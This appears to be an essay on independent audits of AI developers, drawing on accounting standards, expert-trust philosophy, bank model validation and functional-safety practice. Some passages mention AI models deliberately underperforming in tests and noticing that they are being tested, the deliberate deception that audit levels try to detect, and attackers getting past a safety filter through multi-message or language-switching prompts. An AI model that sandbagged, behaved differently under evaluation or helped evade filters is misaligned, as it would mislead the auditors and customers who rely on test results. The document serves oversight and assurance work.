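A generalist auditor can also read the prompts and notice either of two problems in an afternoon. The 300 prompts may be only 30 different requests, each in ten wordings, with all three misses coming from the same request. It may then be fairer to say that the filter failed on one request out of 30, for which the upper limit is about 15%. Or the prompts may all be single questions in English, while the developer's own logs show that real attackers spread a request over several messages or switch languages.

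The auditor can just as easily confirm that the specialist tested the version of the filter that customers use and reported every attempt, and ask what happens when an attacker keeps trying. If each of 100 attempts independently had a 1% chance of getting through, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. A filter that does block 99% of attempts may therefore offer little protection against a determined attacker, unless the developer also suspends accounts that keep trying.

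The auditor has to trust the specialist on whether the prompts include the methods a skilled attacker would use, especially unpublished ones, and on how serious the three misses were. The filter may have let through a paragraph from a school textbook or the one step a would-be attacker was missing, and the auditor may be unable to tell which.

The auditor can reduce the need to trust one specialist by asking a second to write another 300 prompts without seeing the first set. If the filter misses 30 of these, the first set was probably too easy. If it misses three again, the auditor has better reason to rely on the first result, although two specialists who learned from the same published attacks may both overlook the same method.

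### How a novice can choose between experts

If two specialists disagree, the auditor has to decide whom to believe. AI specialists disagree about things that matter to an audit. For example, peralice's results differ from those of Hsu and Arnesen on whether telling a model it is being tested changes its behaviour.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can justifiably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replied that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons can still have good reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good. The alternative is for novices to assess the disputed issue themselves, which *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls "extremely unpromising".

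Goldman compares the novice to a juror who has to decide which of two eyewitnesses to believe. The juror didn't see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Similarly, an auditor can check whether a specialist had access to the real filter, and whether they spent three weeks on it or two days. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for judging experts in general.

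The first is the arguments the experts offer. Many of their statements are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning a novice cannot tell whether they are true. But the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other never does. Goldman considers this a real but inconclusive sign of expertise, and warns that quick, smooth answers may just show practice in debating. AI auditors have an advantage because they can often ask for a demonstration. If the second specialist says the filter has a serious hole, the auditor can watch them send a prompt through it. But nobody can demonstrate that a filter has no holes.

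The second kind of evidence is agreement from other experts. Goldman doubts that a novice should just count how many experts agree, since a guru's thousand slavish followers may add nothing to the guru's opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that relying on the count is often a bad idea, but disputes the general principle behind Goldman's objection, arguing that opinions which depend on one another can sometimes add weight. In AI safety, many specialists use the same public tests and read the same papers, so the auditor should ask how each specialist reached their opinion before counting it separately. Agreement between two specialists who used different methods may be stronger evidence than agreement among eight who ran the same test.

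Third, other experts may have assessed the specialist, for example by awarding a degree or a licence. Goldman points out that credentials rest on agreement with the people who award them. Actuaries have to pass professional exams, but anyone can call themselves an AI red-teamer. A doctorate in machine learning shows that its holder understands models, but not necessarily that they are good at attacking them. The auditor can ask respected specialists about a candidate, but may then need to know whether those specialists are the candidate's friends or rivals.

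The fourth kind of evidence is the experts' interests and biases. Auditors are better at judging this than anything else on the list, because they spend their careers asking who benefits. The IESBA disclosures give them a place to start. But everyone in the field may have some interest. Developers' employees may own shares, testing companies want more testing, and prominent critics have reputations to protect. *Living with Ignorance* considers what novices should do when every available expert may be biased or have interests that differ from their own. One practical answer is to hire specialists whose interests conflict and give most weight to what they agree on. For example, the filter probably fails in Portuguese if both the developer's own tester and a persistent critic say it does.

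Finally, auditors can look at track records, but these are short in AI safety. If a specialist has made five predictions about whether models were safe and all five proved right, the formula for samples without failures rules out only an error rate of 45% or more at 95% confidence. Those predictions also concerned older models, and a prediction that a model is safe can look right simply because nobody has seriously attacked the model yet.

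The auditor can create a better record of the specialist's skill by setting a test. For example, a colleague could prepare ten versions of a filter, secretly weaken some, and ask the specialist to identify them. A specialist who finds most of the planted flaws has shown a relevant skill, at least for the kinds of flaw the colleague could think of. The result also gives the auditor a rough idea of the specialist's detection risk, which is otherwise very hard to estimate.

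Goldman's novice has limited time, money and ability. An auditor may have months, a budget, access to documents and the right to decline the engagement, and so can judge experts much better than the novice can. The auditor is worst placed when all the specialists might share a blind spot. If they do, all five kinds of evidence would favour the wrong answer, and the auditor might have no way to notice.

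### What happens in practice

American inspectors have found auditors doing far less than the standards require. In examples of deficiencies that PCAOB staff published in 2025, some auditors put the company specialist's report in the file and did nothing more to evaluate it. Others never brought in a specialist, although they lacked the skills to do the work themselves.

In one example that is especially relevant to AI, some auditors checked the financial data a specialist had used and understood the main assumptions and methods, but did not test important non-financial data. An actuary's pension estimate, for instance, depends on records of the company's employees. If 500 records are missing, the estimate will be wrong even if every formula is right. Auditors of AI could easily make the same mistake by recalculating the 2.6% without looking at the 300 prompts.

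The PCAOB staff don't say how common these failures are, but they published the list more than four years after stricter rules took effect for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020. PCAOB's *Auditor's Use of the Work of Specialists* had noted that practice varied. Most of the examples concern auditors who accepted too much, and none describes an auditor who wrongly overruled a specialist. IESBA warns that an accountant may feel pressure to defer to an expert's perceived authority. An accountant facing a famous AI researcher would probably feel that pressure strongly.

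These failures happened in fields that are much easier for an auditor to judge than AI. Actuaries can draw on long records of death rates by age, and valuers can often compare a building with similar ones that sold recently. Both professions are established and have widely accepted methods, so an auditor can tell when an actuary's assumption is unusual and ask about it. Few assumptions in AI safety are settled enough for an unusual one to stand out.

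Greenhouse-gas assurance is a closer precedent, because it often takes both engineers and accountants. The IAASB wrote a separate standard for it, ISAE 3410. It will withdraw that standard when ISSA 5000, its general standard for sustainability assurance, takes effect. Suppose a factory reports that it emitted 1,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide by burning a million cubic metres of natural gas. The accountants compare the quantity of gas with the supplier's invoices. The engineers check the meters, ask whether the factory burned anything else, and confirm that a cubic metre of this gas produces about 1.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

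An AI audit team could divide its work in much the same way. The accountants would confirm that the specialist ran 300 prompts on the right version and reported every result, and the specialists would judge whether the prompts were realistic. But there is no accepted factor for converting missed prompts into harm, as there is for converting the factory's gas into emissions. An AI team can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether the filter is good enough, so the criteria have to define "good enough" before the audit starts.

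### Who should lead the team

An accounting firm could lead the audit and hire AI specialists. Accountants know how to check that records are complete, pursue a discrepancy that others want to ignore, and document their work so another auditor can review it. Their firms already have rules on independence and quality. But the partner leading the audit might not realise which test is missing. IESBA counts it as a threat if an accountant cannot understand and explain the expert's findings, and a partner who can only repeat the specialist's summary should not sign the report.

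AI specialists could lead instead, and hire accountants to test records and controls. The IAASB's standard ISAE 3000 lets someone who isn't an accountant give an opinion if they follow ethics and quality rules at least as demanding as those for accountants. Specialists are more likely to notice that the developer tested the wrong thing. But the lead needs extensive training and experience in assurance, which few AI researchers have. A specialist who is skilled at attacking models may spend a month on one interesting weakness and never check whether the list of models was complete. Specialists may also find it harder to criticise methods that they or their friends invented.

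In a consortium, an accounting firm and a technical organisation work as partners, each doing what it is good at. Because neither works for the other, the specialists can object more easily when the accountants want to simplify an awkward finding. The AICPA and AIUC's joint offering partly follows this model. The weakness of a consortium is that each partner may answer only for its own part. The accountants might report that the developer ran its filter tests on schedule, and the specialists that the filter performed well on those tests, with neither taking responsibility for whether they were the right tests.

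The ethics rules that apply to specialists in a consortium depend on how it is structured and what work they do. IESBA discusses an accounting firm that sets up a joint venture with a greenhouse-gas consultancy. If the firm controls the venture, or both belong to the same network, the venture's experts count as the firm's own and must be independent. Otherwise, the rules depend on whether the experts perform assurance work or contribute expertise from their own field. An AI consortium would have to answer the same questions before accepting a client.

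Who should lead an audit depends on the claim. Accountants should lead an audit of whether the developer reviewed all 40 releases, since most of the evidence is in records. Specialists should lead an audit of whether a model can help make a weapon, because choosing the tests is the hardest part. An audit of how the whole company handles risk needs both, and a consortium makes sense if one named person signs the opinion and takes responsibility for all of it. That person should understand the technical work well enough to explain to the developer's engineers, without the specialists' help, why the team reached its conclusion.

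## From evidence to a written opinion

The auditor who signs the opinion on an AI developer has to turn test results, interview notes and specialists' reports into one conclusion that outsiders can use. Some of this evidence will usually contradict the rest, and the auditor must consider all of it, whether it supports the company's claim or counts against it.

Suppose the developer states, "Last year our safety team finished its review of every release before customers received it." The auditor compares all 40 releases with their reviews and confirms the claim for 39. The exception is Model C, the most capable of the year's three new models. Customers received it on 2 June, but the safety team didn't finish its review until 11 June.

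### Materiality when no money is at stake

A financial auditor can compare a $2 million error with the company's profits, but the developer's auditor has no similar figure to use. Materiality under the IAASB's ISAE 3000 depends on users' decisions, so the auditor has to consider what the hospital and other customers would do differently if they knew about Model C.

Percentages can mislead here. The exception is one release in 40 (2.5%), but it is also one launch in three. If Model C handled 60% of customers' requests from its first day, the nine days account for about 1.5% of the year's requests (0.6 × 9/365, assuming steady use). All these figures are correct, so an auditor who picks one after finding the exception can make it look serious or trivial. It is better to decide before testing which measure the users care about.

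ISAE 3000 also lists factors other than size, including how many people the matter affects, whether someone acted deliberately, whether the company broke a law, and what it had previously told users. The exception matters more if the developer had advertised that it never launches a model without a finished review. The standard assigns no weights to these factors. In one of its examples, a hospital's emergency department meets three criteria for value for money and narrowly misses a fourth, and the auditor has to judge whether the department passes as a whole.

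Frequency matters partly because it can suggest the cause. The auditor checked all 40 releases, so the one exception found is the only one, whereas an exception in a sample would suggest that there were others. Small errors can also add up, so the auditor lists every uncorrected error that is not clearly trivial and judges them both individually and together. If reviewers had also finished reviewing four minor updates an hour late, the auditor might dismiss each delay on its own. But together with the Model C exception, the delays would suggest that nothing in the developer's software stops an unreviewed release.

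A compensating control, such as the second team's tests after release, can reduce the severity of the exception, but it cannot make the developer's statement true, because that statement is about when the review ended. If the developer had instead claimed that no release exposed customers to serious danger, the second team's tests would be direct evidence for the claim.

### The four opinions

In an unmodified opinion, the auditor concludes that the statement is correct in all material respects. A qualified opinion makes the same conclusion "except for" a described problem. In an adverse opinion, the auditor concludes that the statement is wrong, and in a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give a conclusion because there is too little evidence. The choice between the last three depends on what kind of problem the auditor has and how far it spreads:

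| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found an error | Qualified | Adverse |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified | Disclaimer |

A problem is pervasive if it extends beyond specific parts of the subject, affects or could affect a substantial proportion of it, or concerns a disclosure that users need in order to understand the rest. The IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised)* uses almost the same definition for audits of accounts.

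The auditor could give the developer an unmodified opinion only in unusual circumstances. For example, if the reviewers had completed every test and approved the results by 1 June, and spent the next ten days correcting an appendix that could not have changed their decision, the auditor could treat the late finish as immaterial.

The developer could also correct its statement so that it describes the exception. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor must normally still give a qualified or adverse conclusion about what the developer did. The auditor may give an unmodified conclusion only if the terms of the engagement specifically require a conclusion on the statement, and the report must then include a paragraph drawing attention to Model C. A reader who sees only the word "unmodified" might not realise that the developer had broken its own rule and truthfully reported it.

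The auditor would probably give a qualified opinion if the weapons tests were still running on 2 June and a manager had misread their status. The mistake would be material because customers would want to know about it, but it would have affected only one release. The auditor has good evidence for the other 39, and the developer's software has since blocked any launch with unfinished tests.

Now suppose that nearly all customers switched to Model C on its first day, and that the chief executive had ordered the launch over the safety team's written objection. Although the other 39 reviews took place, the developer knowingly skipped the one that covered most of what its customers were using, so the auditor could reasonably call the problem pervasive and give an adverse opinion.

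An auditor can disclaim a conclusion only if they cannot tell how much of the statement is true. Suppose the release log gives 1 June as the date when the Model C review ended, and the auditor learns the real date only from an engineer's messages. Somebody must have entered a false date or changed it later. The dates of the other 39 reviews come from the same log, and the developer refuses to hand over the log's editing history. If the auditor can date those reviews from emails or customers' records, there is no gap in the evidence. Otherwise the auditor should disclaim a conclusion or withdraw, and a disclaimer must still describe what the auditor knows about Model C.

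American audits of financial controls leave less room for compromise. The PCAOB's AS 2201 requires an adverse opinion if there is even one material weakness, and a disclaimer or withdrawal if anyone restricts the scope of the work. Applying this to AI makes some sense, because a favourable opinion "except for" the most capable model covers the releases that worried people least. The drawback is that a contained mistake and a general failure of controls get the same opinion, so readers have to study the explanation to tell them apart. An auditor working under ISAE 3000 should at least consider whether an opinion with such an exception would still be useful to anyone.

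### The same finding at two levels of assurance

In a reasonable assurance engagement, the qualified opinion might read:

> In our opinion, except for the release of Model C nine days before the safety team finished its review, the developer's statement is correct in all material respects.

With limited assurance, it might read:

> Except for the release of Model C nine days before the safety team finished its review, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer's statement is materially wrong.

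Both auditors report the same exception, and both had to investigate it properly. Even an auditor giving limited assurance who suspects a material error must do more work until the matter is settled. The first auditor vouches for the other 39 releases, while the second did less work on them and found nothing odd. ISAE 3000 requires the second auditor to state in the report that its level of assurance is "substantially lower".

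The standard's model wording for adverse conclusions and disclaimers is the same at both levels of assurance, so readers need to check the level most carefully when the conclusion is favourable. ICAEW (2019), the accountants' institute for England and Wales, saw "underlying issues" in how ISAE 3000 separates the two levels, which affect when limited assurance is meaningful. If accountants find the boundary difficult, a hospital's purchasing department is unlikely to infer it from a conclusion worded as a double negative.

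### What a careful reader checks

The hospital's vendor builds its software on the developer's model, so the hospital might receive the developer's audit report along with the vendor's sales material. The opinion takes up a few lines, and its usefulness to the hospital depends mostly on the rest of the report.

The hospital should first find out what the auditor examined. The report may cover models sold to customers but not those the developer uses internally, or release reviews but not security. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to list such exclusions with the reason for each. The reason can be more informative than the exclusion itself, because an area left out when the company denied access is a concern in a way that an inapplicable one is not. The hospital should also check the criteria the auditor used, especially if the company wrote them. ISAE 3000 rejects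 loose phrases such as "in substantial compliance" and warns against saying that an auditor worked "by reference to" the standard.

The opinion also covers a set period, which for last year's reviews ended on 31 December. An auditor who signed the report in March had to consider relevant events up to the signing date, but has no duty to test anything after it. A hospital that reads the report in July may be using a model that the developer released in May.

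Phrases such as "management has represented that" show where the auditor relied on the company's word. Auditors must obtain written representations, including a statement that the company has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. These representations are not sufficient evidence on their own, and they do not reduce the other evidence the auditor needs. If the only support for a sentence about undisclosed models is a letter from the chief executive, the hospital should treat that sentence as the chief executive's claim.

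The hospital should also look for duties left to the customer, such as having a doctor check each summary. Open Exam Prep's *17.4 Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls* gives the SOC 2 term for these duties, "complementary user entity controls". If the hospital bought the software so that doctors could stop checking, its actual arrangement is less safe than the one the opinion describes. The vendor's report may also use the "carve-out" method, which describes a supplier's service but excludes the supplier's controls. If the vendor carves out the AI developer, the report will not cover the release reviews.

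The list of exceptions is worth reading even when the opinion is clean because, according to Schellman, exceptions in testing are quite common and do not automatically lead to a qualified opinion. Conversely, a qualified opinion may not matter to a particular customer. Linford & Co's *SOC Qualified Opinions & What they Mean for Your Organization* advises readers to weigh the problem against the services they use. For example, a customer may not depend on the physical security of a company that failed in that area. The hospital could discount the Model C finding if its vendor never used Model C, but it should still ask whether the June problem could affect the model its vendor does use.

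Finally, the auditor may have written the report for other people. ISAE 3000 allows auditors to restrict a report to named users, such as a regulator that set its own criteria. The absence of a restriction does not by itself mean that the auditor owes the hospital a legal duty. If the vendor offers only a badge on its website, the hospital should ask for the report behind it, since auditors who follow ISAE 3000 may not report by symbol unless they also make a written report readily available.

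### The expectation gap

Few readers will check all this, and many will conclude from the word "audited" that the product is safe. Auditors use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what readers think an audit provides and what it actually provides.

Readers can take an audit opinion to mean more than it does, and financial regulators have struggled with this problem even in reports for investors. After a company repairs a material weakness, it can hire an auditor to confirm the repair. When the PCAOB drafted rules for this, it proposed that the auditor say the weakness "has been eliminated". According to PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 4*, some commenters objected that readers might think no deficiencies remained in that area, although lesser ones could persist. Under the current standard, PCAOB's *AS 6115*, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the weakness "continues to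 exist", and that opinion does not cover the company's controls overall. AS 2201 similarly forbids auditors to report that they noted no lesser deficiencies, because they are not required to look for them.

Expectations of AI audits are already high. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, predicts that AI auditors "will act like financial accounting firms" and verify safety protocols and legal compliance. A reader who expects this could easily mistake an opinion on the timing of 40 reviews for a finding that the developer's models are safe.

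Companies pay for audits largely because of the impression they make, so a company may benefit if its customers read too much into a narrow opinion. Auditors have some power to prevent this. If the developer publishes the audit report in a brochure that also calls its models "independently proven safe", ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to read the rest of the brochure and discuss any material inconsistency with the company. The auditor can also withhold the report or withdraw from the engagement. That rule would not cover a separate advertisement that uses the word "audited", so the auditor should restrict such advertising in the contract. The auditor could also state in the first lines of the opinion what it does not cover, in words that are hard to misread, such as "We did not assess whether any model is safe".

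### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits so that readers know how far they can rely on them. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to audits of frontier developers. Each higher level requires more time and access, covers more of the company, and takes less on trust. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
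|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Typical access | Black-box access to several versions, with word probabilities and written reasoning; a few internal documents; key staff | Gray-box access to key systems; internal safety documents; samples of logs; staff in several departments | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or decision | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections |
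| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; gaps between documents and practice; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware supplies | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
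| Example conclusion | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule for one deployment | The auditor saw all major training runs, and there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
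| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Achievable already | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with prompt investment | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with prompt investment |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They admit that AAL-1 engagements are "not enough to qualify as audits according to some standards" in other fields, but still call them audits because the evidence is better than a company's self-assessment.

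The list of things each level cannot detect is the best part of the scheme. Conventional audit reports rarely include anything as blunt. From the list, the hospital would learn that an AAL-1 auditor could easily miss the early launch of Model C, because that launch was a gap between documents and practice. An AAL-2 auditor would catch it only if it was among the launches examined.

The names are less helpful. AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", a term accountants also use, but the two are not equivalent. AAL-1 auditors take the company's representations largely at face value, whereas under ISAE 3000 representations alone cannot support a conclusion at any level. The AAL-1 example in the table, "no evidence" that a system helps with cyberattacks, could also give readers false reassurance, because an AAL-1 audit cannot detect abilities that only skilled testers can bring out.

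A single grade also mixes up how much of the company an auditor examined with how sure the auditor is. An auditor who has never seen a model's weights could be very sure that the safety team reviewed 39 releases on time, but know little about the company's security. ISAE 3000 handles this better by allowing separate conclusions on different parts of the subject, each with its own level of assurance.

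On balance, the grades would be informative to a reader who sees the whole table, but one who sees only "AAL-1 audit" would think too well of the company. Calling AAL-1 an assessment and keeping the word "audit" for AAL-2 and above would prevent most of this misunderstanding, with few drawbacks. The paper's authors have a stake in this question, since several work at organisations that would do such audits, among them METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

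### Whether the 2026 forecasts have held

The forecast for AAL-1 was safe, since such work had already taken place. Its cost estimate may be low for some engagements. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that a single METR investigation of a hacking incident used $400,000 in tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for model use. OpenAI paid for the credits. Investigating an incident differs from a routine audit, but the computing for this investigation cost about as much as the estimate for an entire AAL-1 engagement.

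The forecast that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 looks too early, at least for ordinary practice. AAL-2 calls for accredited auditors, and California's SB 813 aims to certify independent verifiers only by 2028. In September, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) was still surveying bills, executive actions and industry plans. According to Stan, the six companies that promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December have set January dates for their control standards, so they may hire some auditors before those standards are ready.

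The forecast is harder to fault if it is read as a claim about what auditors could do if developers cooperated. Brundage and colleagues made it conditional on investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods, and did not define a test for readiness. The task has also become harder since January, because AAL-2 auditors are supposed to investigate whether models deliberately underperform in tests, and the newest models are much more likely to consider that they are being tested.

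The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 have not yet passed, but a working AAL-3 audit in early 2027 seems very unlikely. Early 2027 is only weeks away, and the six companies are still hiring their first auditors under the agreement. An AAL-3 audit also requires white-box access to every model, years of monitoring, and payment from someone other than the developer.

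## Methods from banking, safety engineering and product certification

Audits at the higher assurance levels may be years away, but other industries have long faced the same problem. Banks, chemical plants, chip makers, medical-device companies and aircraft manufacturers all have to satisfy an examiner that a complicated technical system is good enough to use, and the examiner usually could not have built it. Each of these fields has also had an expensive or deadly failure despite its examiners, and AI auditors can learn as much from those failures as from the methods.

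### Model validation in banks

Banks use mathematical models to price loans, value investments and estimate how much they could lose. In April 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. Under this guidance, the people who validate a model should generally not be its developers or users, or have a stake in the result. They usually work for the bank, so validation is an internal control rather than an assurance audit.

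The guiding principle is "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch has the wrong incentives, and one who can't follow the mathematics lacks competence. A reviewer with neither problem may still achieve nothing if the bank can ignore the findings.

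The 2011 guidance suggests measuring influence by looking for past cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of validation. An auditor of the AI developer could likewise list every objection the safety team raised last year and find out what happened to each.

Validation has three parts. To judge conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's data, assumptions and design, and change the inputs slightly to see whether the outputs change sharply. Once the bank is using the model, validators monitor it, compare it with other models, and track how often staff override its output. Frequent overrides suggest that the model needs revising. The hospital's vendor could collect similar evidence by recording how often doctors correct a drafted summary.

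The remaining part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a model estimates each day's "value at risk", here a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, the bank should see two or three larger losses. If the model is right, the chance of five or more is 11%, but the chance of ten or more is only about 0.03%, so ten would be strong evidence against the model. An auditor can similarly check medical summaries against patients' records, but has no such record to show whether a model would have helped somebody make a weapon.

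Validation failed at JPMorgan less than a year after the guidance came out. In January 2012 the bank's investment office adopted a new value-at-risk model that cut its reported risk from $132 million to $66 million. The office later lost about $6 billion. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the bank's own investigation, which found that staff ran the model by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets. It also found that the modeller's boss told him to "keep the pressure on" the validators, and that there is some evidence they sped up their review as a result.

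One spreadsheet also contained a simple mistake. To measure how far a rate had moved, it should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates. Instead, it divided by their sum:

(new − old) / (new + old) instead of (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

The sum is twice the average, so every movement looked half as large as it was. Anyone who recalculated a few figures by hand could have caught the error. The validators probably had the skill to catch it, but the people whose work they were checking were able to rush them.

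### What replaced SR 11-7

US regulators withdrew the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026, along with related documents on credit scoring and money laundering (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but relaxes much of the rest. The 2011 text called for banks to review every model at least once a year, but the new one lets each bank decide how often. It also states that validation quality depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

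Another change is relevant to cases like the early launch of Model C. The 2011 guidance let banks use an unvalidated model when validation was not feasible, for example because data were scarce. Under the new text, a bank may do so for "an urgent business need" if it considers the model's limitations and adds suitable controls. A developer under a similar rule could describe almost any launch as urgent. An auditor would have to check whether the extra controls were in place from the first day.

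The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a coming request for information on how banks use such systems. For now, a bank that uses a language model to summarise loan files has to rely on its general risk management. The exclusion is a reason to be cautious about applying bank validation to AI, but not evidence that effective challenge would fail.

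To adapt the method, an AI developer would need a validation team whose members do not build models, and an outside auditor would test whether that team had any effect. Validators would also have to assess text, which can't be compared with a single correct value. Banks already face another difficulty, because they often buy models from vendors that withhold the code and data. The Federal Reserve still expects them to study the design and monitor the results. Under the guidance, banks should also consider risks that affect several models at once. The hospital should do the same, since five of its products might depend on one developer's model and fail together.

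### Functional safety

In a chemical plant, a sensor may measure the pressure in a reactor and a controller may close a valve if the pressure gets too high. Engineers call the protection that such active systems provide "functional safety". The main international standard is IEC 61508, first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. A company that follows it analyses the hazards, decides how much each safety function has to reduce the risk, and gives the function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. At SIL 1, a function that the plant rarely needs may fail at most one in ten times that it is needed. Each further level is ten times stricter, so the limit at SIL 4 is one in 10,000.

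Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a simple device. A valve that breaks without anyone noticing stays broken until the next test, which on average is half a test interval away. The chance that it is broken when the plant needs it is therefore roughly

failure rate × test interval / 2

If the valve has one hidden dangerous failure per million hours and the plant tests it once a year (every 8,760 hours), the result is 0.0044, or about one in 230, which is within the range for SIL 2. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety* that once the plant is running, its operators recalculate the figure from recorded failures. If the valve is worse than they expected, they test it more often. The extra testing shortens the time that a broken valve goes unnoticed, but it doesn't make the valve more reliable.

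Failure-rate calculations do not work for software, which doesn't wear out. A programming mistake is present from the start and causes harm only under certain conditions. IEC 61508 therefore specifies how developers should write safety software, with stricter demands at higher safety integrity levels. For example, they might avoid programming features that are hard to verify, use certified tools, and analyse the code automatically for errors. This approach, called process assurance, relies on evidence about how a product was made instead of a measured failure rate.

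An independent assessor then checks whether the company met the standard. In the procedure Lundteigen describes, the assessor spot-checks the main documents, questions staff, and looks for anything the company has overlooked. IEC 61511, the version of the standard for the process industries, requires an assessment before start-up and further ones during operation. One or two people typically spend a few days preparing and another day or two on the visit and interviews. That may be enough time to assess a familiar design that uses certified parts, but it would be far too little for a frontier AI developer.

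### Independence that rises with the danger

IEC 61508 requires more independent assessors at higher safety integrity levels (SILs), as set out in a table that Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces. An independent person is enough at SIL 1. SIL 2 requires an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 an independent organisation. Where the table offers a choice, the standard favours the more independent assessor if the company has little experience with similar designs, the design is complex, or the technology is new. Almost any frontier AI model would meet all of these conditions.

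According to Omron, which makes industrial control equipment, a separate unit within the same company can qualify as an "independent organisation" if it has its own management and resources. The engineering company ABB adds that IEC 61511 has looser independence requirements, which don't depend on the safety integrity level (SIL). An AI scheme that copied the table would have to state whether a developer's own safety department could count as an independent organisation. It should not count for the most dangerous models.

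A calculated failure rate can also make a device look safer than it is. The formula for the valve assumes that a test leaves the device working, but a test can leave it disabled. In 2005 a fuel tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England, and the explosion injured more than 40 people. The tank's gauge had stuck, and a separate switch that should have stopped the filling didn't work. After an earlier test, nobody had fitted the padlock that held the switch's lever in the working position, because staff didn't know what the padlock was for. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by turning off a safety filter for a test and forgetting to turn it back on.

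### AI under IEC 61508

Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI in safety functions. The standard calls for an exact specification, but much of an AI system's specification is implicit in its training data. Reviewers cannot check a trained model the way they check ordinary code, and the model is too complex to verify fully and too unpredictable to trust in an emergency.

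Engineers once made similar objections to all software. Until the 1980s, safety systems used electrical relays, and many specialists thought programmable controllers too opaque, too easy to change and too likely to hide faults. The industry overcame these objections partly by restricting the software enough that people could verify it. Developers can't easily do this with a language model, which is useful largely because it accepts almost any input.

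The draft third edition would cover some AI. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* includes "class I" software algorithms in its scope, and "class II" algorithms if the developer also meets ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class I is roughly AI that engineers can assess with existing methods, and class II is AI that needs additional methods. Class III, for which nobody has adequate methods, remains outside the scope, although the hardware that runs it can have a SIL. A large language model would probably belong to class III. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the new edition. One part of TS 22440, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

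For now, the most useful idea from functional safety is to put a simple safeguard around a complicated system. The hospital's vendor could add a short conventional program that checks each drafted summary against the allergy field in the patient's record and holds back any that omits a listed allergy. An assessor could read that program line by line and test it thoroughly, even if nobody understands the language model. The program would miss allergies recorded only in a doctor's free-text notes, and a similar program could not recognise every dangerous answer about weapons.

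### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British law has required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. The company writes the case, and a regulator or independent assessor looks for flaws in it.

The hospital's vendor might claim that its software drops a recorded allergy from no more than one summary per 1,000 at this hospital. Its test on 6,000 records supports this only if three further claims are true: the test records resemble this hospital's, the vendor tested the version that doctors use, and the pharmacists counted omissions correctly. The vendor has to give evidence for each. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the three, their confidence that all three are true could be as low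 as 85%. Setting out the argument this way shows where more evidence would help most.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier AI developers to review safety cases as well as test results, because a safety case explains what the results imply. Safety cases suit new technology because they do not need a fixed list of tests. But they also let the company choose the argument, and people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find reasons to believe it is.

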